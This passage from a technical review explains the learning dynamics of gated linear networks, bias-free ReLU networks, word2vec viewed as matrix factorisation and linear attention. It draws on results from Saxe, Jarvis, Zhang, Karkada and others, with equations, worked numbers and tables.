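
This is the equation for a deep linear network, except that each pathway has its own input-output correlation. The gates appear only inside the averages.

If all these correlation matrices share the same singular vectors and the weights start aligned with them, the modes separate as before. Let Be be the strength of one mode in We, Bp the product of its strengths along pathway p, and S(p) and D(j, p) the mode's entries in the two correlation matrices. Then

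τ dBe/dt = sum over pathways p through We of (Bp without Be) · [S(p) − sum over j of BjD(j, p)].

A pathway thus learns faster if it is on for more examples, as long as those examples require similar responses, because this raises S(p). A weight matrix learns faster if it belongs to more pathways, because it receives an error signal from each.

Saxe and colleagues first apply the equations to the exclusive-or (XOR) problem. The inputs are (±1, ±1), and the target depends on whether the two numbers have the same sign. An ordinary linear network learns nothing here because Σyx is zero. In a gated network with four pathways, each on for one example, every pathway has s = √2/4 and an input variance of ½. Each pathway's strength follows the usual S-shaped curve to 0.71, where the output is exactly right. The predicted loss closely matched that of ReLU networks with 128 hidden units and small random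 starting weights, even though no gates were specified for those networks.

### One shared pathway and two separate ones

A small example shows how pathways compete. A network has to produce the output 1 from the input 1 in two equally common contexts. It has one two-layer pathway that is always on and two others that are each on in only one context. Let u be the strength of the shared pathway and w the strength of each separate one. In either context the remaining error is r = 1 − u − w, and the reduced equations become

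τ du/dt = 2u·r

τ dw/dt = w·r.

The shared pathway grows twice as fast relative to its size because it learns from twice as many examples. Dividing one equation by the other shows that u/u0 = (w/w0)² throughout training. If all three pathways start at 0.001, training ends with u = 0.97 and w = 0.03. Trained alone, the shared pathway would be half learned at 3.45τ and a separate pathway at 6.91τ, so the shared pathway removes most of the error before the separate pathways have grown much.

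The separate pathways could have solved the task without the shared one. But in a third context, for which the network has no trained separate pathway, the shared pathway alone gives an output of 0.97, close to the correct value.

How much the shared pathway dominates depends on the starting weights. If every pathway starts at 0.1 instead of 0.001, the shared one ends at 0.73. If the separate pathways start at 0.1 and the shared one at 0.001, the separate ones supply 92% of the output. More contexts favour the shared pathway. With ten contexts and all strengths starting at 0.001, each separate pathway ends at 0.002.

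### Routing many tasks through one layer

Saxe and colleagues study this race in a larger network with M groups of input units, M groups of output units and two hidden layers. On each trial, the network must map a pattern from one input group to one output group and ignore the rest. The gates select the relevant groups, while the weights between the hidden layers are always on. Each input group trains with only K of the output groups, so training leaves out some routes.

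Each set of input or output weights belongs to K trained routes, and the hidden weights belong to all KM. Let B1 be a mode's strength in both the input and the output weights, and B2 its strength in the hidden weights. The equations reduce to

τ dB1/dt = (1/M)·B1B2·(S − B1²B2D)

τ dB2/dt = B1²·(S − B1²B2D).

Gradient flow preserves M·B1² − B2², so after training from small weights, the hidden strength is about √M times as large as the others.

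Alternatively, each of the M² routes could have its own hidden pathway. For M = 10, S = D = 1 and starting weights of 0.2, Saxe and colleagues' equations give a half-learning time of 17τ when all routes share the hidden layer and 413τ when none do. These times come from different networks, but they infer from them that the most widely shared structure will also win when several compete inside one network, as it did in the small example.

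In a simulation with seven input and seven output groups, the network trained on 28 of the 49 routes and then handled the other 21 perfectly. It had learned to represent a pattern the same way whichever input group it came from. With ten groups, transfer became reliable once training covered about 40% of the routes. Large starting weights also gave zero training error, but each input group kept its own random representation and the network failed on the untrained routes. The earlier distinction between rich and lazy learning therefore matters for generalisation here.

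Saxe and colleagues found the same 40% threshold with transformed images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The tasks combined up to 100 ways of scrambling the images with 100 ways of permuting the labels. When they added leaky ReLU units on MNIST, about 25% was enough. But in all these experiments the gates already specified which input and output to connect, so the network had to learn a common representation without having to learn to route the signals separately.

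### Matching a ReLU network to a gated one

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) use the race to work out which gates a ReLU network will develop. Recording when each ReLU unit is on is always enough to build an exact gated copy, but that copy might have as many pathways as the original has units. They therefore look for a copy with few pathways, which they call a rectified linear network.

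In their simplest test, Jarvis and colleagues add a third input to XOR. This input is Δ for examples with target 1 and −Δ for those with target −1, so a linear boundary can separate the classes for any Δ above zero. They compare two sets of gates, one with a pathway for each class and the other with a pathway for each of the four examples.

The reduced equations predict which set of pathways learns faster. When a pathway is on for both examples of a class, the examples' first two inputs cancel, leaving a strength of Δ/2. A pathway that is on for a single example has a strength of √(2 + Δ²)/4. The two strengths are equal at Δ = √(2/3) ≈ 0.82. At Δ = 0.5 they are 0.25 and 0.375, so the four-pathway solution should be learned faster, even though a linear boundary would solve the task.

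Simulated ReLU networks followed the loss curve of the faster gated network over the whole range of Δ. They switched to a nonlinear boundary near the predicted value of Δ, well before the task required one. This result tests a prediction about which gates training will favour, which a fit to a known set of gates would not do. However, Jarvis and colleagues chose the two candidates by intuition.

### Why hidden units respond to mixtures

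In their main experiment, the input specifies an object and one of three contexts. Some of the object's properties are the same in every context, while others should appear in the output in only one context. The ReLU network behaved like a gated network with one pathway that is always on and three pathways that are each on in two contexts. No hidden unit was specific to a single context, although an obvious solution would be to give each context its own group of hidden units.

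Suppose half the objects have a property, but the network should report it only in context 1. A pathway that is always on can sum a contribution from the object and one from the context, but it can't make the object's contribution depend on the context. The other pathways supply that dependence. The table gives one possible set of contributions for an object with the property.

| Context | Always on | Off in context 1 | Off in context 2 | Off in context 3 | Total |
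|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | – | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | −1/3 | – | 1/6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 | – | 0 |

No single pathway gives the correct answer in any context. Each responds to a mixture of contexts and makes errors that the others cancel. Neuroscientists call a cell's response to a combination of task variables mixed selectivity. Jarvis and colleagues call the ReLU network's mixed selectivity structured because the units form a few groups with consistent roles, though an experimenter who recorded single units might see only a confusing mixture.

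They prove part of this account by showing that, with one hidden layer, the useful units must either gate by context alone or respond to a single example. The main step uses the fact that a unit's input is the sum of an object weight and a context weight. A unit therefore cannot be on for object 1 in context 1 and object 2 in context 2 but off for the two opposite pairings. The first condition makes the sum of all four weights positive, while the second makes the same sum zero or negative.

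Jarvis and colleagues also state that only one set of gates, apart from symmetries such as renumbering the units, reproduces the ReLU network's loss curve, and that this set learns fastest of those available. Part of the proof shows that removing an input or output feature can't increase a pathway's largest strength, which favours pathways that use all the features. The last step compares pathways that are on in one context with pathways that are on in two. Strength alone doesn't determine which learns faster, because once the always-on pathway has learned all it can, an object's remaining errors sum to zero over the three contexts. The errors in context 1 are therefore exactly opposite to the combined errors in contexts 2 and 3. Jarvis and colleagues instead simulated both options, and the pathways that were on in two contexts learned faster and matched the ReLU network.

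The evidence for the match also comes from simulation. The loss curves, samples of the outputs, and maps of the distances between hidden representations all agreed closely. The pattern continued with four or five contexts, where each contextual pathway was off in just one context.

Adding a second hidden layer made the match less exact. All units in the first layer stayed on for every input, so that layer was effectively linear, and the second layer did the gating. The timing of learning varied across 100 runs because the weights didn't always align with the task's modes as cleanly as the theory assumes. The gated network showed similar variation, and typical runs of the two networks agreed closely.

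### ReLU networks without biases

For some data sets, a ReLU network learns exactly like a linear network, so it needs no special gates. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024) prove this in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* for two-layer networks with one output and no bias terms. The proof requires symmetric data, meaning that for every input x with target y, the data also contain −x with target −y. Zero-mean Gaussian inputs with a linear target satisfy this in the limit of infinite data.

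A unit without a bias is on for one member of each such pair and off for the other. Both members contribute the same amount to Σxx and Σyx, since (−y)(−x) = yx. The unit therefore learns from the same correlations as a linear unit, but from half as many examples, whatever direction its weights point in.

The rest of the argument assumes small starting weights. Early in training, the hidden units' input weights then all line up along one direction, each in proportion to the unit's output weight. The ReLU function equals half its input plus half the input's absolute value. If the positive and negative output weights have the same sum of squares, as they do in a very wide network, the absolute-value terms cancel in the output and only the linear part remains.

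From then on, the ReLU network computes the same function as a linear network at half the speed, with weights √2 times as large. If the linear network half-learns a mode at 3.45τ, the ReLU network half-learns it at 6.91τ. With leaky ReLU units that multiply negative inputs by 0.5, the time is 4.60τ. In simulations that started from small random weights, the weights differed from the predicted ones by less than 0.3%.

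This agreement comes from a limit on what these networks can compute. Without biases, a two-layer ReLU network is a linear function plus a function that has the same value at x and −x. When the targets change sign with the inputs, only the linear part can help fit them. For the inputs ±1 and ±2 with targets ±1 and ±8, the network's best fit is ±3.4 and ±6.8. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding a mirrored copy of every example, as an earlier study did, can therefore prevent a network from learning a nonlinear task it might otherwise have learned.

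On other data sets, a ReLU network behaves like several linear networks. If all inputs are perpendicular to each other, one group of hidden units learns the examples with positive labels and another learns those with negative labels, each acting as a separate linear network. On a task like XOR, the ReLU network's loss curve matched that of four linear networks, each trained on one example, as the gated solution predicts.

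Deeper ReLU networks without biases can learn some nonlinear functions even from symmetric data. When the target was linear, Zhang and colleagues found that the first and last layers had nearly the same rank-one structure as in a deep linear network, while the middle layers had rank two. They proved that weights that reach this form keep it and follow the deep linear equations up to constant factors. It is a conjecture that training from small weights leads to this form.

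### Linear models as guides to practical networks

Researchers disagree about how far such results apply to the networks people use. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* compares deep linear networks to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, simple systems that physicists solved exactly and used to build intuition about more complicated ones. It argues that the main obstacle to a theory is the complexity of training rather than a lack of measurements. Researchers can measure every weight and gradient, so they can check directly whether a prediction from a simple model holds in a larger one.

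Several results support this approach. The S-shaped curves approximately described a tanh network, and silent alignment appeared in ReLU networks trained on images. The XOR experiments go further because the networks learned nonlinear functions and still followed curves calculated from linear pathways. Zhang and colleagues exclude biases, but *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* reports that adding them brought the learning dynamics of ReLU networks closer to those of linear models. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' view that biases matter for nonlinear tasks, since a network can learn like a linear one for a time and still end with a nonlinear function.

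The main objection to gated models is that someone has to supply the gates. Saxe and colleagues leave the choice of gates to future work. Jarvis and colleagues propose a clustering method that recovers the pathways in their contextual task, but it needs a ReLU network to copy them from. They acknowledge that a gated copy with many pathways would be as hard to interpret as the original network. Another option is to fix each unit's gates and train only its linear weights, as *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Generalized Gated Linear Networks* (2022) does with frozen-gate ReLU networks.

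A related objection is that linear models can't learn new nonlinear features. A linear pathway can find useful directions in its input, but if its gates are fixed, it can't learn to respond to a different set of examples. ReLU units can learn to do this, and Kunin and colleagues' work on unequal layers suggests that it is an important part of how they learn features. In Jarvis and colleagues' contextual task with one hidden layer, the gates stayed the same from the start, so the close match there doesn't test whether linear models can account for this kind of learning. Zhang and colleagues warn that studying nonlinear behaviour generally means leaving the conditions under which ReLU networks act like linear ones. Earlier sections described cases where linear results did not carry over to nonlinear networks: the linear formula did not predict how much they forget, and ReLU units made concept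 directions less consistent.

The race between pathways partly answers the first objection, because it can predict which of several possible sets of gates will win. The best evidence is the switch at Δ = √(2/3), but that case involved only two candidates and four examples, and nobody has a comparable list for a large image or language model. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* accepts provisional assumptions about a network's weights as long as theorists eventually derive them from first principles, and gates specified in advance need to be derived in the same way. It also predicts that a theory of realistic networks will fail in many small, handcrafted cases. The closest numerical matches between gated and ReLU networks come from such cases, so they are weak evidence about networks at practical scale.

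## Word embeddings and linear attention

Most of the close numerical matches so far come from small artificial tasks. The theory can be tested more realistically on word2vec, a widely used method that learns a vector for each word from ordinary text, because a slightly simplified version follows the same equations as a two-layer linear network. A related reduction works for attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different positions in its input, but only without the softmax and on an artificial regression task.

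### From word pairs to a target matrix

Word2vec trains on pairs of words. The words in a positive pair occur near each other in the text, and the algorithm draws negative pairs at random. If m is the inner product of the two words' vectors, the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)) for a positive pair and log(1 + exp(m)) for a negative pair. Training therefore raises m for words that often occur together and lowers it for other words.

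Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, expand both costs around m = 0 and keep the terms up to m². Apart from a constant and a factor of 2, a positive pair then costs m²/4 − m and a negative pair m²/4 + m. Let p be the total weight that training gives to a pair of words as a positive example, and n its total weight as a negative one. Together they contribute

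(p + n)·m²/4 − (p − n)·m,

which is lowest at m = 2(p − n)/(p + n). These best values form a target matrix M*. If training applies the same weighting factor to a pair in both roles, its entries are

M*ij = 2(Pij − PiPj) / (Pij + PiPj),

where Pi is the frequency of word i and Pij the frequency with which words i and j occur in the same stretch of text. The entry is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do.

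Completing the square turns each pair's contribution into (p + n)(m − M*ij)²/4 plus a constant. If p + n is the same for every pair, the loss is proportional to ‖WWᵀ − M*‖², apart from the constant, where the rows of W are the word vectors. This is the error of a two-layer linear network that takes one-hot words as inputs and has weights W1 = Wᵀ and W2 = W, with M* in place of Σyx.

Requiring p + n to be constant plays the same role as whitening, since it stops common words such as "the" from dominating the loss. Karkada and colleagues argue that word2vec approximately meets this requirement through techniques such as skipping many occurrences of frequent words. For arbitrary weights, nobody knows which low-rank solution training reaches.

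### Topics before finer distinctions

If the word vectors start aligned with the eigenvectors of M*, a mode with eigenvalue λ follows

du/dt = u(λ − u)

in suitable units of time. This is the logistic equation again, so each mode rises along an S-shaped curve, and modes with large eigenvalues rise first. Karkada and colleagues also derive that very small random weights follow the same path, apart from a rotation of the embedding space. The derivation drops terms that become small in this limit, and they leave a rigorous bound on those terms to later work. Each new mode adds one dimension to the space that the vectors occupy, until the model has used all its dimensions.

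Suppose a text contains four equally common words: "naval", "artillery", "piano" and "orchestra". Each word occurs near itself twice as often as it would by chance, near the other word on its topic 4/3 times as often, and near each word on the other topic a third as often. The corresponding entries of M* are 0.67, 0.29 and −1. The pattern that separates the two topics has eigenvalue 2.95, and those that separate the words within a topic have eigenvalue 0.38. From a starting strength of 0.001, the model has half-learned the topics after 2.7 time units and the individual words after 15.6.

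The pattern that all four words share has eigenvalue −1.05, and the model never learns it because WWᵀ can't have negative eigenvalues. This limitation matters little for vocabularies of realistic size. With 10,000 words, Karkada and colleagues found 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues, far more than the 200 dimensions of their word vectors.

On Wikipedia, the leading modes also corresponded to topics. The words closest to the first component were personal names such as "jones", "scott" and "gary", which suggest biographies. The second component was close to "government" and "council", and the third to "adjacent", "located" and "bay". Around the eleventh component, the topic was war, but by the hundredth, the closest words no longer had a clear theme.

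*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) connects this order to the earlier results on hierarchies. If words sit on a symmetric tree and occur together less often the further apart they are, the dominant modes that split the tree are ordered by strength from coarse to fine. This explains the strengths of the modes, but the order in which they are learned also depends on the learning rule.

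Other models and losses need not produce the same order. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found that a recurrent language model learned parts of speech before topics. The order likely differs because word2vec ignores word order within its window, which discards much of the evidence about grammar. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that a factorised model of next-word prediction learns all modes simultaneously under a suitably weighted squared loss. Strongest-first learning therefore depends on the loss as well as on the product of two matrices.

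### Comparison with real word2vec training

Karkada and colleagues trained both models on English Wikipedia from November 2023. After they removed articles with fewer than 500 words, 1.58 million articles and 2 billion words remained. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words and gave each a vector with 200 entries. They tested the models on Google's analogy set, where the task is to supply the fourth word in sequences such as "man, woman, king, queen", and on two collections of human similarity ratings.

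| Method | Analogies correct | MEN similarity | WordSim353 similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Direct factorisation of M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Factorisation of positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Factorisation of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of Pij/(PiPj), and positive PMI replaces its negative values with 0. With unlimited dimensions and equal weighting, word2vec's optimum is the PMI matrix. But PMI goes to minus infinity for words that never occur together, so a least-squares fit with 200 dimensions uses most of its capacity to fit rare pairs. M* is close to PMI for moderate values and stays between −2 and 2. M* and positive PMI do almost equally well on the similarity ratings, so the better evidence for M* comes from the analogies and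 from the components themselves, which match word2vec's much more closely under M*. The vocabulary covers only 53% of the analogy pairs.

The S-shaped curves fitted the simplified model well, even though training used random batches, ordinary step sizes and fairly large starting weights. In word2vec, the modes mixed slightly. To find the cause, Karkada and colleagues changed one part of word2vec at a time, using a separate collection of 41 million words. Approximating the loss barely changed how the singular values grew, whereas equalising the pair weights produced the clean separation. Word2vec therefore still approximately learns strong modes first and grows in rank, but fully independent modes are partly a product of the simplification. The theory also gives each word a single vector, while standard word2vec uses one vector when the word is the centre of a pair and another when it is the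 context.

### Analogies and the modes learned late

Analogies rely on the consistent concept directions described earlier. For each kind of analogy, Karkada and colleagues took about 30 word pairs and computed the difference between the two words' vectors in each pair, such as past tense minus participle. The matrix of inner products between these differences had eigenvalues that looked like those of random noise plus one large outlier, much like noisy data with one teacher mode. The average difference accounted for over 90% of the outlier.

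Most of this shared difference comes from a few leading modes. Later modes mainly add variation specific to each pair, so as the rank increases, the outlier first grows relative to the noise and then shrinks. Consistency can therefore peak during training, as it did in the two-concept model. Analogy accuracy doesn't always fall afterwards, because the extra dimensions also move competing words further from the correct answer.

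### Regression from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies how this ability develops on a regression task. Each prompt contains N examples, each an input x with a target y = w·x, followed by a new input xq whose target the model must predict. The vector w changes from prompt to prompt, so memorising it doesn't help. The inputs have D entries and covariance Λ.

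An attention layer has several heads. Each uses key and query matrices to compare positions in the prompt and a value matrix to decide what to pass on. A transformer applies softmax, which turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to 1. Linear attention leaves softmax out. If some unneeded weights start at zero, they stay there, and the prediction becomes

sum over heads of v·βᵀUxq,

where β is the average of yx over the examples, v is a single value weight, and U is the product of the key and query matrices. The prediction is still nonlinear in the prompt, because it multiplies y, x and xq. But it is linear in the D² products of an entry of β with an entry of xq, so a layer with H heads is equivalent to a two-layer linear network with these products as inputs, H hidden units and one output.

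### One drop in the loss

Theoretical work often merges the key and query matrices into a single matrix U and trains it directly. The equivalent linear network has one output and therefore one mode. When training starts from small weights, the loss stays on a plateau, then drops once to its minimum.

When the inputs are white, Zhang and colleagues solve the whole course of training. The prediction is σ(t)·βᵀxq, and σ(t) follows the earlier formula for a mode with unequal input variance, with

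s = √D and d = 1 + (1 + D)/N.

With 4 input dimensions, 31 examples and a starting strength of 0.001, the mode is half learned at 1.86τ, and σ ends at 1/d, or 0.86. With white inputs and unlimited examples, β equals w and the best σ is 1, but a short prompt gives a noisy β, so the network learns to shrink its prediction. For other input covariances, the trained layer approximately performs least-squares regression on the examples in the prompt.

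### A series of drops

Transformers normally keep keys and queries separate. In the simplest version, each head has one key vector k and one query vector q, and the prediction is

sum over heads of v·(βᵀk)(qᵀxq).

Each head's vectors k and q can represent only one pair of directions, so the layer needs D heads to solve the task. When training starts from small weights, one head first aligns both vectors with the highest-variance principal component of the inputs. Other heads then learn the remaining components one at a time, in order of decreasing variance, and the loss plateaus before each drop. The loss landscape has 2^D stationary functions, one for every subset of components, but training visits only D + 1 of them.

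Each prediction multiplies three trainable factors, as in a linear network with three matrices. Zhang and colleagues propose, from simulations and partial derivations, that v and the lengths of k and q grow together in the active head while the other heads hardly change. For a component with variance λ,

τ dv/dt = λ²v² − λ³·[1 + (1 + tr Λ/λ)/N]·v⁵,

where tr Λ is the total variance. The first term matches the earlier three-matrix equation with s = λ². A head whose weights start at 0.1 along its component therefore leaves the plateau after about 10τ/λ². In their main simulation the variances were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives about 63τ, 111τ, 250τ and 1,000τ. Numerical solutions of the equation closely matched the simulated value weights.

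On each plateau the layer performs principal component regression, fitting the examples using only the components it has learned. For each learned component e, it estimates the slope of y along e as βᵀe/λ and multiplies this by the size of xq along e, then adds up the results. The table gives the loss on each plateau for that simulation, calculated from their formula.

| Components learned | Loss with 31 examples | Loss with unlimited examples |
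|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

A single step can add more than one component. If a head's key and query matrices have rank R, all R pairs of vectors share one value weight. Once that weight has grown, it speeds up learning of the remaining pairs in the head. With eight input dimensions, Zhang and colleagues saw eight clear plateaus at rank 1, four at rank 2 and two at rank 4. Larger starting weights also shortened the plateaus, and with the largest, the loss declined exponentially instead.

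Merged and separate key and query weights can compute the same functions if there are enough heads, and they reach the same solution. But the rank grows gradually only with separate weights, so the choice of parametrisation matters for theories of training. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also merges keys and queries, which can remove the intermediate plateaus.

When Zhang and colleagues put softmax back in simulations on the same small task, the merged version still had one abrupt drop and the separate version still had several, with slower phases between them. *Attention-based PCA* (2026) offers a partial explanation by showing that, for Gaussian inputs and very long prompts, a softmax head with a rank-one key-query product behaves as a linear operator. Text isn't Gaussian, and a full transformer also has nonlinear feed-forward layers, so neither result extends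 directly to language models.

### Stepwise learning in transformers

Modes also have a natural definition for language models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) defines them using the singular value decomposition of a matrix that relates contexts to their continuations. In a simple example where a full stop can precede either a capitalised word or a new line, one mode represents the average continuation and another represents the contrast between the two. A direct test of the linear theory would track such modes during pretraining and compare the order in which they are learned with their strengths, but the available measurements are less direct.

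Small transformers trained on synthetic data learn in stages. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), all heads of a one-block model first attended to the statistically most important positions, then specialised in different ones. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained a transformer on an artificial grammar with nested word categories. The model had separated the broadest categories by step 24,000, the middle level by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000. Linear networks learn hierarchical data in the same order, but the evidence for the transformer is a two-dimensional picture of its word vectors, which doesn't measure mode strengths.

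Large language models also learn simple statistics first. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' predictions first followed the frequencies of single words, then those of longer and longer word sequences. The same phases appeared in transformers and in two other architectures. The first phase resembles the early stage in which a linear network with biases produces the average target, but the phases are ordered by the length of word sequences, not by the strength of modes.

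Measurements of the weights themselves agree less well with the theory. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) tracked the singular values of weight matrices in GPT-2 and LLaMA models with up to 2 billion parameters. The distribution of these values changed early and then stabilised, in step with the validation loss, which gives two phases instead of a long series of steps. This doesn't rule out sequential learning, because a distribution may not show the order in which individual values grow, and Martin and colleagues' analysis predicts a continuous process when there are very many modes.

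*The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* (2026) reports that effective rank fell during training, whereas a simple reading of the theory predicts that it would rise. In a model with 355 million parameters and a modified form of attention, the effective rank of the first layer's attention fell from about 100 at step 1,000 to 4.58 at step 4,000. An initial fall is compatible with linear networks, because random starting weights keep the effective rank high until the first strong mode outgrows them. Linear theory would then predict a recovery as weaker modes appear, but the share of layers with an effective rank of at most 5 rose from 50% at step 4,000 to 92% by step 23,000.

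The output layer can also lag behind the layers below it. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied the readout, the matrix that turns a language model's last hidden state into scores for each possible next token. In three Pythia models, the readout reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. The 1-billion-parameter model's hidden state after "The keys to the cabinet", taken from early in training, gave "is" a higher score than "are" with the readout from the same point in training. The readout from the end of training reversed that order when applied to the same hidden state, so the state already contained information that the early output didn't reflect.

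In silent alignment, the hidden layer also changes before the output improves, but both layers align and grow together. He et al. found that raising only the readout's learning rate in models with 31 million parameters made the readout develop earlier and closed the gap sooner, with little effect on the final loss. The balanced formulas leave out such differences in speed between layers. He et al. also found that describing how the Pythia readouts changed took far more ordinary principal components than sparse features, so a short list of spectral modes may describe this layer poorly even if its training has distinct stages.
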